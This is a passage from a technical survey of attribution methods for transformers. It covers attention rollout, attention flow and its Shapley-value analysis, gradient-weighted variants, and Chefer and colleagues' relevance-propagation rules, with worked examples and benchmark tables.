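The residual connection needs edges too, because it carries each token's old vector straight up. If attention did nothing except average the old vectors $V_{l-1}$, the layer would compute

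$$V_l=V_{l-1}+\bar A^lV_{l-1}=(\bar A^l+I)\,V_{l-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which links every token to itself. The rows of $\bar A^l+I$ sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

$$\hat A^l=\tfrac12\bar A^l+\tfrac12I$$

Rollout treats each weight as a proportion. If a token takes 45% of its new vector from position 2, and position 2 took 20% of its own from input word 1, then 9% of the token comes from word 1 along that path. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding up all the paths is the same as multiplying the tables:

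$$R=\hat A^L\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^1$$

For a classifier, the explanation is the row of $R$ that belongs to the class token. It sums to 1.

Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of an edge, like the width of a pipe. For each input token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that can pass between that token and the class token in the top layer without exceeding any edge's capacity. The amount entering each intermediate node must equal the amount leaving it. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge, and paths that share an edge share its capacity. Because the algorithm runs separately for each input token, the scores need not sum to 1.

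Abnar and Zuidema give a time complexity of $O(dn^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. The rollout bound holds if only the class token's row is computed, since the full matrix product takes on the order of $n^3$ steps per layer. For a ViT with 12 layers and 197 tokens, $dn^2$ is about 470,000 and $d^2n^4$ is about 217 billion. These are worst-case bounds, but they make flow practical only for short texts.

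### A worked example

Take two tokens and two layers, with these attention weights:

$$\bar A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad\bar A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing each table half and half with the identity gives

$$\hat A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad\hat A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.55&0.45\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the classifier uses the first token, which in the last layer draws 0.55 from position 1 and 0.45 from position 2. Rollout gives input 1 a score of 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585 and input 2 a score of 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.415. Flow replaces each product with a minimum, so input 1 gets min(0.55, 0.9) + min(0.45, 0.2) = 0.75 and input 2 gets min(0.55, 0.1) + min(0.45, 0.8) = 0.55.

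| Score of | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product of the layers without the residual | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rollout | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Flow | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Raw attention scores input 2 far above input 1, while rollout and flow score input 1 higher. Most of the change from raw attention to rollout comes from tracing the weights back, but the residual reverses the order. If attention is weighted by $\lambda$ and the residual by $1-\lambda$, rollout gives input 1 a score of $1-1.1\lambda+0.54\lambda^2$. Input 1 leads when $\lambda$ is below about 0.68, and at $\lambda=0.2$ its score is 0.80. Setting $\lambda$ to ½ is therefore an assumption that affects the result, and Abnar and Zuidema did not measure the value.

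### The first experiments

Abnar and Zuidema chose a task in which the word that determines the answer is known. Given the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", the model predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In this example, it should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". Their transformer had six layers, eight heads and a class token, and it was right 96% of the time.

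As a reference they used blank-out, a form of leave-one-out that replaces one word at a time with an "unknown" token and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. They also compared the scores with input gradients. These are the average rank correlations on 2,000 test sentences:

| | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
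| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both methods clearly beat raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where little mixing has happened, does almost as well against blank-out as either method in the last layer. Rollout's low figures in layer 1 are also odd. Rollout differs from raw attention in that layer only by the identity matrix, which halves the weights of the other tokens without changing their order and moves the class token to first place. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must therefore come entirely from the class token's own score.

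The advantage nearly disappeared on a larger model. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. On 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all of which Abnar and Zuidema call very low. They also tested BERT on sentences with a masked pronoun. In "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love", only flow matched the pronoun that the model rated more likely. They considered flow more reliable overall, and suggested that its looser treatment of the attention weights does less harm when the weights rest on so many simplifying assumptions.

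An early application shows how hard flow can be to interpret. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) investigated why translation models sometimes drop a "not". They computed the flow from the decoder, the part that writes the translation, back to the source words, and found nothing that would help to detect or fix the omissions. They concluded that the cause was not simply a lack of information reaching the decoder. But maximum flow measures how much could have passed through the attention weights, so a high value is weak evidence that the negation got through.

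### What the attention graph leaves out

An attention weight scales a value vector but does not measure its length. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore replaces the weight with the length of the weighted vector. Rollout's residual share of one half is also wrong, at least for BERT-like models. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens and found a share considerably below one half.

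*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) tested how much these omissions matter. It kept rollout's multiplication but added the missing components, one by one, to the tables being multiplied. It then compared the resulting scores with the norm of gradient × input on BERT models for sentiment (SST-2), inference between two sentences (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| Content of each layer's table | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
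|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no residual | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual of ½ (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Value norms, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Value norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first LayerNorm | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

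Ordinary rollout is nearly useless here, and on SST-2 it tends to rank the words in the wrong order. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the value vectors and a realistic residual. Adding only the first of the block's two LayerNorms makes the result much worse, so modeling more of the block does not always help. The reference is itself an attribution method, so the table shows agreement with gradients rather than accuracy, but the differences are too large to ignore.

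GlobEnc still leaves out the MLP's direct effect, because the MLP is non-linear and Modarressi and colleagues could not split its output into one part per token. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) also argues that attention weights cannot be faithful because they are only one part of the block, and proposes Value Zeroing, a score that covers the whole block.

Rollout has two further limits that changing the residual weight cannot fix. It cannot show that a token counted against the prediction, because attention weights and their products are never negative. Like raw attention, it is also not class-specific, since the calculation does not involve the classifier. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates what each patch contributes to the class token, regardless of which logit is highest.

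### The drift towards early tokens

Abnar and Zuidema tested models in which every token can attend to every other. Most large language models use causal masking, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned that with causal masking, both methods would favour the start of the text, and users would have to correct for this.

To see why, suppose three tokens each attend equally to themselves and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the last token's weights on the three inputs are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33. After two layers without the residual, they are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the model's weight matrices stay bounded and there is no residual connection, the product of causal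 attention tables converges exponentially to the first token as layers are added, regardless of the text. A sliding window, which limits how far back each token can attend, slows the convergence but does not prevent it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) draws on other theoretical work about deep decoders to argue that rollout may not give clear attributions in models with many layers and long inputs.

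Trained language models do not actually behave like this. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the discrepancy to the residual and measure its strength in each layer. With $X_l$ for the token vectors after the attention step in layer $l$ and $U_l$ for what attention added to them, the weight of attention is

$$\lambda_l=\frac{\lVert X_l\rVert+\lVert U_l\rVert-\lVert X_{l-1}\rVert}{2\lVert X_l\rVert}$$

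This is 0 if attention adds nothing and 1 if the old vectors are zero. In their theory, rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum of all $\lambda_l$ grows without limit as layers are added, and avoids the collapse if the sum stays finite. Setting every $\lambda_l$ to ½ therefore only delays the collapse.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the measured weights on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each position in a 256-token text, they averaged the size of the gradient over a thousand texts. They then compared this profile with the one rollout predicts, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Over 30 combinations of model and data set, the mean distance was 0.62 without the residual, 0.60 with the fixed ½ and 0.09 with the measured weights. This is strong evidence against the fixed ½, but it doesn't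 show that rollout with the measured weights explains individual predictions, because the test uses averages by position and, for some of the models, they removed the influence of the words on attention altogether.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extends the attention flow graph to models with a decoder. It divides each score by a factor that depends on position, chosen so that all tokens score the same when all capacities in the graph are equal.

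### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Flow seemed to have a theoretical advantage over rollout. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) linked it to the Shapley value, which gives each player in a game its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Shapley values guarantee that a player that never changes the payoff gets zero, two players with the same effect get the same score, and the scores add up to the total payoff. They proved that raw attention and leave-one-out cannot be Shapley values except in degenerate cases, and stated that the same argument rules out rollout.

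Their result for flow requires that the players all be tokens in the same layer and that the payoff be the total flow through the graph. They acknowledge that the second condition limits what the result can mean, because the payoff doesn't measure whether the prediction was correct. In their proof, the algorithm computes one maximum flow for the whole graph. They argue that blocking one token then removes exactly that token's share, since tokens in the same layer aren't connected to each other.

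Metzger and colleagues found the gap, which is that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a node that can pass on only 0.5. The total delivered is 0.5 whether one token sends or both do, so each token's contribution depends on whether the other has already joined. Each token's Shapley value would be 0.25, but a maximum-flow algorithm may assign 0.5 to one and nothing to the other, which breaks the guarantee of equal treatment.

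Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, add that the maximum flow is often not unique. In the worked example, a single flow between the first token and both inputs has a maximum of 1, but input 1 can receive any share from 0.45 to 0.75 of it, so the choice of solution determines which input scores higher. When they built the same graph in two directions, the two versions gave different scores for every sentence they tried. These scores therefore cannot be Shapley values, which are unique by definition.

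One repair, by Metzger and colleagues, computes a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema had done, and defines a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Another, by Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, keeps the single flow and adds a penalty that grows as any edge becomes nearly empty or nearly full, which leaves exactly one best solution. In both cases the scores are Shapley values because the payoff is a plain sum, which also made the game theory redundant in the work of Eggen and colleagues. The correspondence, which Metzger and colleagues themselves call trivial, provides a guarantee about how flow is divided but not about the model's prediction.

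### Adding gradients

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also changed the capacities. Besides attention weights, they tried the weights multiplied by their gradients, with negative products set to zero, which makes the result class-specific. They tested the variants on text classifiers by masking the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of the tokens and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability. Higher is better:

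| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five data sets, which reverses the ranking Abnar and Zuidema found on their small model. Including gradients in the capacities improved flow on all five. On four of them, though, integrated gradients came within 0.03 of the best flow variant without using the attention graph.

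For images, *GMAR* (2025) adds gradients to rollout. GMAR replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted one. One backward pass from the predicted class gives the gradients $G_h$ for each head $h$, and the head's weight is its share of their total size:

$$w_h=\frac{\lVert G_h\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert G_k\rVert}$$

The test used a large ViT on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. "Average drop" is the percentage of confidence lost when the model is given only what the map highlights, and "average increase" is the percentage of images for which confidence rises. Insertion and deletion measure the class's probability as pixels are added or removed in order of their scores.

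| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L2 norm | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

GMAR beats rollout on all four measures and Grad-CAM on two. Its maps are class-specific only in a narrow sense, because the class affects them only through the head weights. The published algorithm uses the same head weights in every layer, although heads with the same number in different layers have no particular connection. Taking the norm of the gradient also discards its sign, so a head that counts against the class can get a large weight.

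*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) uses gradients for almost the opposite purpose. It corrects rollout with absolute gradients to remove the classifier's influence and show only how attention behaves. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues kept rollout's product of layers but weighted the attention matrices by relevance as well as gradients.

### Rollout as a propagation operator

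Even without causal masking, rollout can show less as the number of layers grows. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) treats the rollout table as an operator that spreads weight among the tokens, and applies classical results on products of such tables. Its main measure is the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest total difference between any two rows. The coefficient ranges from 0, when all rows are the same, to 1, when two rows have nothing in common. In the worked example, the coefficients of the two layers are 0.7 and 0.3, and that of their product is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. When the rollout table's coefficient is close to 0, the scores are nearly the same whichever row the user reads.

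Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. Accuracy hardly changed with depth, but the Dobrushin coefficient of the rollout table, averaged over the test data, fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The common row was not uniform, and it was further from uniform in trained models than in randomly initialised ones, so training does affect it. Rollout and approximate SHAP scores shared between 50% and 78% of their top six measurements on average, but their correlation over all 72 was close to zero.

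*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) describes a related loss of detail in text. In six language models, three of them with causal masking, rollout concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and gave very similar results for different sentences.

Rollout is still widely used. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey listed it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. Others now claim less for it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* keeps rollout because it stays close to the model's attention tables. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that such methods show the routing inside the model but don't measure a token's influence on the prediction. Biccari and colleagues agree, and use rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, "not as a causal explanation or faithful attribution".

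## The first relevance propagation through transformers (2019–2021)

Attention rollout leaves out the value vectors, the MLP and the classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can account for all three, but it needs a rule for every operation, and the 2015 rules did not cover attention or LayerNorm. The first study to apply LRP to a transformer avoided part of this problem by stopping the propagation before it reached the input.

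### Ranking attention heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used relevance propagation to find which attention heads a translation model depends on. Their models translated English into Russian, German or French and had 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They propagated the logit of the highest-scoring output word back to one encoder layer, added up the relevance of each head's output neurons, and averaged the result over many sentences. They did not propagate relevance all the way to the input words because they only wanted scores for heads.

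The rules came from earlier work on translation models with recurrent networks. A weighted sum follows the basic proportional rule. When two numbers are multiplied, each gets a share of the relevance in proportion to its size, so in 0.5 × 4 the first factor gets one ninth and the second gets eight ninths. This preserves the total relevance, but the split is arbitrary, because setting either factor to zero would make the whole product zero. The rules ignore non-linear activation functions.

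In each layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest. Many of these attended to the neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject. In the first layer, the most relevant head attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to one of the two least frequent words in 83% of sentences that contained an uncommon word.

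Voita and colleagues also checked the ranking by pruning heads, a method that does not depend on LRP. They gave each head a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the English–Russian model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and the heads with recognisable functions were removed last. This supports the ranking, although some functions moved to other heads during pruning, so the pruned model differs somewhat from the one analysed with LRP.

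### Taylor expansions for softmax and LayerNorm

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Voita, Sennrich and Titov propagated relevance all the way back to the words to measure how much each new word of a translation depends on the source sentence and how much on the translated words before it. Conservation suits this question because it makes each score a share of a fixed total. They used the alpha-beta rule with all the weight on positive contributions, so no share could be negative.

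For softmax, LayerNorm and residual connections, which they considered outside the form that Bach and his co-authors had required, they used a first-order Taylor expansion around zero. If an operation $f$ has $n$ inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$z_i=\frac{f(0)}{n}+x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The first term divides the value at zero equally among the inputs, and the second is gradient × input for this one operation. For example, a softmax over matches of 2, 1 and 0 gives a first attention weight of 0.67. The three matches contribute 0.56, −0.05 and 0.11 to that weight. These add up to 0.62 rather than 0.67 because the expansion is approximate. The alpha-beta rule then drops the negative contribution and rescales the others to shares of 0.83 and 0.17, which guarantees conservation however accurate the expansion is. The third match gets 17% of the relevance even though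 it is zero, entirely because of the first term.

With this method, Voita and colleagues found that the source sentence's share falls as the translation gets longer. Replacing the translation so far with the start of an unrelated sentence, even just its first word, also reduces the share sharply. This fits a known failure in which translation models ignore the source and produce fluent but unrelated text. Models trained on more sentence pairs relied more on the source. But the shares depend on the researchers' decision to ignore negative contributions, which they made after looking at heatmaps and finding the alternative's patterns unreasonable.

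### Chefer, Gur and Wolf's rules

In December 2020, Chefer and colleagues published the first widely used version of LRP for transformers, which later papers call Transformer Attribution. It starts with a relevance of 1 for the class being explained and 0 for all the others. For an operation with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, the general rule is

$$R_i=\sum_jx_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{R_j}{y_j}$$

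For a linear layer this is the basic proportional rule. The usual variant for ReLU networks keeps only positive activations and positive weights. With GELU, an activation of −0.1 can meet a weight of −2 and contribute +0.2, which that variant would discard. Chefer and colleagues therefore select by the sign of the product:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(a_iw_{ij})^+}{\sum_h(a_hw_{hj})^+}\,R_j$$

where $^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If an output is the sum of 6 and −1 and carries a relevance of 5, the basic rule gives its inputs 6 and −1, while this one gives them 5 and 0. The total is still 5, but the evidence against the class has disappeared. Apart from the treatment of biases, this is the same rule that Voita, Sennrich and Titov had used.

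The new theory concerns residual connections and the matrix products inside attention, in both of which relevance has to go to two sets of activations. Chefer and colleagues prove that the general rule conserves total relevance for addition but doubles it for matrix multiplication.

To see why, suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5, and suppose its relevance is also 5. The rule assigns relevance of 3 and 2 to the two attention weights, which accounts for the full 5. It then assigns 3 and 2 to the values as well, so the total is 10, because each product's relevance is assigned in full to both of its factors.

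Addition has a different problem. The paper's example adds two vectors whose entries nearly cancel:

$$u=\begin{pmatrix}e^a\\e^b\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}1-e^a\\1-e^b\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The vectors $u$ and $v$ sum to (1, 1), so the rule gives $u$ the relevances $e^a$ and $e^b$, and gives $v$ the relevances $1-e^a$ and $1-e^b$. These four relevances still add up to 2. But if $a$ is 10, the two scores in the first position are about 22,026 and −22,025, and scores that large would obscure everything else in the map.

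### The normalisation that repairs both

Chefer and colleagues correct both problems with one formula. Let $S$ be the total relevance arriving at the operation, and let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the rule assigns to its two inputs. The corrected scores for $u$ are

$$\bar R^u=R^u\cdot\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u}$$

and those for $v$ follow the same pattern. The first fraction sets the share that each input receives, and the second rescales its scores to add up to that share. The paper proves that the two shares add up to $S$ and that each lies between 0 and $S$.

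For matrix multiplication, the two inputs have equal totals, so each gets half the relevance. In the attention example, the weights receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the values, which brings the total back to 5. This even split is a convention, and the proof does not show that attention weights and values should get equal credit.

In the exploding example with $a=b=10$, normalisation gives every entry of $u$ and $v$ a relevance of about 0.5. These values are manageable, but the relevance of $v$ has changed from negative to positive, even though $v$ pulled the sum down.

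The correction can also move relevance from one position to another, because it applies a single factor to the whole of $u$ and another to the whole of $v$. Suppose $u$ is (3, 1), $v$ is (−2, 1) and each position of their sum has a relevance of 1:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ before normalisation | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| $v$ before normalisation | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| $u$ after normalisation | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
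| $v$ after normalisation | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The grand total is 2 both times, but position 1 now has all of it, and position 2, which had a relevance of 1, has none. In a transformer, these positions can belong to different tokens. The proof also bounds only the total for each input, so large positive and negative scores within $u$ can still cancel. At a residual connection, the correction has an effect only when $S_u$ and $S_v$ have opposite signs, and the paper does not report how often that happens in a trained network.

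### From relevance to a map

The final map does not consist of the relevance that arrives at the input. Chefer and colleagues instead read off the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention weights in each block $b$ and multiply it by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to those weights. They remove the negative products, average over the heads ($\mathbb E_h$) and add the identity matrix for the residual connection. Then they multiply the blocks together, as rollout does:

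$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb E_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\big)^+,\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and block 1 is closest to the output. The class token's row of $C$, excluding the class token's own entry, gives one score per patch. These scores form a grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

| Step | What happens to the total relevance |
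|---|---|
| Positive-only rule in layers with weights | Conserved, without the opposing evidence |
| General rule at a residual connection | Conserved, but single scores can explode |
| General rule at a matrix multiplication | Doubled |
| Normalisation | Restored, though signs and positions can change |
| Multiplication by the attention gradient | No longer conserved |
| Removal of negative products | No longer conserved |
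| Identity matrix and product over blocks | No longer conserved |

The method conserves relevance during propagation but not when it builds the map, so a score of 0.2 does not mean that a patch contributed 20% of the logit. No patch can have a negative score. The paper gives no separate rules for softmax and LayerNorm, for which Voita, Sennrich and Titov had needed an approximation.

### Results on ImageNet and on text

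Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on ViT-base with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and computed the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. For segmentation, they compared the maps with human-drawn outlines on 4,276 images and measured the overlap as mean intersection over union (mIoU).

| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher) | Segmentation mIoU (higher) |
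|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

Partial LRP follows the 2019 head study and stops at the attention weights of the last block. It did far better than unmodified LRP, which continues to the pixels, so most of the loss in quality seems to occur between those weights and the pixels. The comparison is not entirely fair, because unmodified LRP scores each pixel separately, while the other methods produce smooth maps enlarged from patches. The resulting speckled maps overlap poorly with solid outlines. Grad-CAM's weak result depends on which layer the researchers took its features from.

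They also repeated the test for the correct class instead of the predicted one. Transformer Attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04, while partial LRP stayed at 19.64 and unmodified LRP barely changed, so the two LRP variants were not class-specific in practice. Both variants also gave nearly identical maps for either object in pictures with two objects.

Three ablations, in which the researchers left out parts of the method, suggest where its advantage comes from:

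| Version | Most relevant first (lower) | Least relevant first (higher) | mIoU (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention weights in place of their gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Only the block closest to the output | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Only a block near the input | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

Using only the last block works nearly as well as the full method, so the product over blocks adds little. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mostly from combining relevance with gradients. But the ablations do not show whether the new propagation rules were necessary, because none of them removes the normalisation or replaces relevance with plain attention weights.

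On text, the researchers had BERT classify film reviews and compared the highest-scoring tokens with passages that people had marked as reasons for the verdict. Their method matched these passages best at every cut-off from 10 to 80 tokens. They point out that the annotators had marked whole sentences, which favours partial LRP because it highlights words for and against the verdict within the same sentence. Tokenisation had some odd effects on their own maps. BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two halves supported opposite verdicts.

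Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, later combined these rules with the head functions from 2019. They propagated relevance only through heads that tracked a grammatical relation or a fixed relative position. On five classification data sets, they report an improvement of more than 3.56% over eight earlier methods in tests that mask the highest-scoring tokens. However, if a model relies on other heads, the map cannot show their contribution.

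### Why the same authors dropped LRP

Transformer Attribution handles only self-attention, in which the tokens of one sequence attend to each other. Many models for images and text also use cross-attention, in which the tokens of one sequence attend to those of another. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, also by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), extended the approach to these models and removed LRP from it. Other papers call the resulting method GAE or TransMM.

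TransMM replaces the relevance of each attention weight with the weight itself:

$$\bar A=\mathbb E_h\big((\nabla A\odot A)^+\big)$$

This is the same ingredient that Grad-SAM adds up over layers. TransMM instead keeps a running table $R^{xy}$ of how much each token in list $x$ depends on each token in list $y$. At the start, every token depends only on itself, so $R^{ss}$ and $R^{qq}$ are identity matrices and $R^{sq}$ is zero. The method then goes through the layers in forward order. When the tokens of list $s$ attend to each other, it updates

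$$R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A\,R^{ss},\qquad R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+\bar A\,R^{sq}$$

The first update multiplies $R^{ss}$ by $I+\bar A$, so for a plain ViT it is rollout with gradient-weighted attention. The second passes on what the tokens had already absorbed from the other list. When list $s$ attends to list $q$, the updates are

$$R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+(\bar R^{ss})^\top\bar A\,\bar R^{qq},\qquad R^{ss}\leftarrow R^{ss}+\bar A\,R^{qs}$$

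The bars on $\bar R^{ss}$ and $\bar R^{qq}$ mark a normalisation that subtracts the identity matrix, scales each row of the remainder to sum to 1, and adds the identity back. Without this step, each token's dependence on itself would outweigh the relevance it had gathered from other tokens, because gradients make the accumulated attention values small.

The practical argument for dropping LRP was that it requires special code for every layer of a network, while TransMM needs only the attention weights and their gradients. Chefer and colleagues also compared versions with and without LRP. The lower rows cover LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures.

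| Test | With LRP | Without LRP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, most relevant removed first (lower) | 17.03 | 17.32 |
| ViT, least relevant removed first (higher) | 54.16 | 54.61 |
| LXMERT, image, most relevant first (lower) | 51.10 | 51.10 |
| LXMERT, image, least relevant first (higher) | 62.41 | 63.24 |
| LXMERT, text, most relevant first (lower) | 21.68 | 21.61 |
| LXMERT, text, least relevant first (higher) | 48.25 | 48.70 |

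LRP helped in only one of the six rows, and only slightly. The 2020 ablations did not include this comparison. It suggests that the rules for residual connections and matrix products had contributed almost nothing to the published results. It is weaker evidence against LRP in general, because LRP only supplied weights here for a map that did not conserve relevance anyway, and its rules for softmax and LayerNorm were still undeveloped.

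The new update rules mattered more for cross-attention. Chefer and colleagues turned explanations of DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects, into object masks. TransMM reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution and 0.1 for rollout. The test was lenient, requiring an overlap of only 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5 and leaving out small objects. Without the normalisation, TransMM's score fell to 11.7. It fell to 0.1 when each update replaced the old table instead of adding to it. That change amounts to ignoring the residual connections, so most of the method's success on DETR depends on the term taken from rollout.

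### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Both methods are still common baselines. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, tested Transformer Attribution on a ViT that classifies photographs of Mexican buildings. Some of these photographs have records of where people looked. Insertion and deletion are the same kind of test as in the GMAR comparison.

| Method | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Correlation with gaze (higher) | Instability (lower) |
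|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.848 | 0.345 | 0.410 | 2.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.820 | 0.414 | 0.388 | 6.22 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.867 | 0.325 | 0.447 | 13.51 |
| SAW | 0.861 | 0.296 | 0.458 | 3.79 |
| AttnLRP | 0.552 | 0.315 | 0.417 | 6.11 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.878 | 0.282 | 0.489 | 3.59 |

SAW multiplies attention weights by their gradients before rollout, much as TransMM does. It roughly matches Transformer Attribution on insertion and does better in the other three columns, which again suggests that the LRP step is unnecessary. Ayyar and colleagues' RFEM-Class also starts from gradient-weighted attention, but keeps only the unusually high values in each head. AttnLRP is a 2024 method with a complete set of propagation rules. Scores varied considerably from image to image, so the small differences in the first three columns mean little, though the instability of Transformer Attribution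 is harder to dismiss.

*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) questions the removal of negative products in both methods. Suppose one head attends to a patch with a weight of 0.9 and a gradient of −0.3, and another with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.3. The products are −0.27 and 0.03. Their sum counts against the class, but removing the negative product gives the patch a positive score. The paper compares TransMM with a signed version that keeps the negative gradients, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each joined to a picture of a zebra. Removing the most relevant patches first gave similar results for both. Removing the least relevant first favoured the signed version, because this removed the zebra, which was competing with the correct class. However, the signed version worked poorly on pictures of a single object unless the researchers added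 a second object, so discarding negative products has a practical justification.

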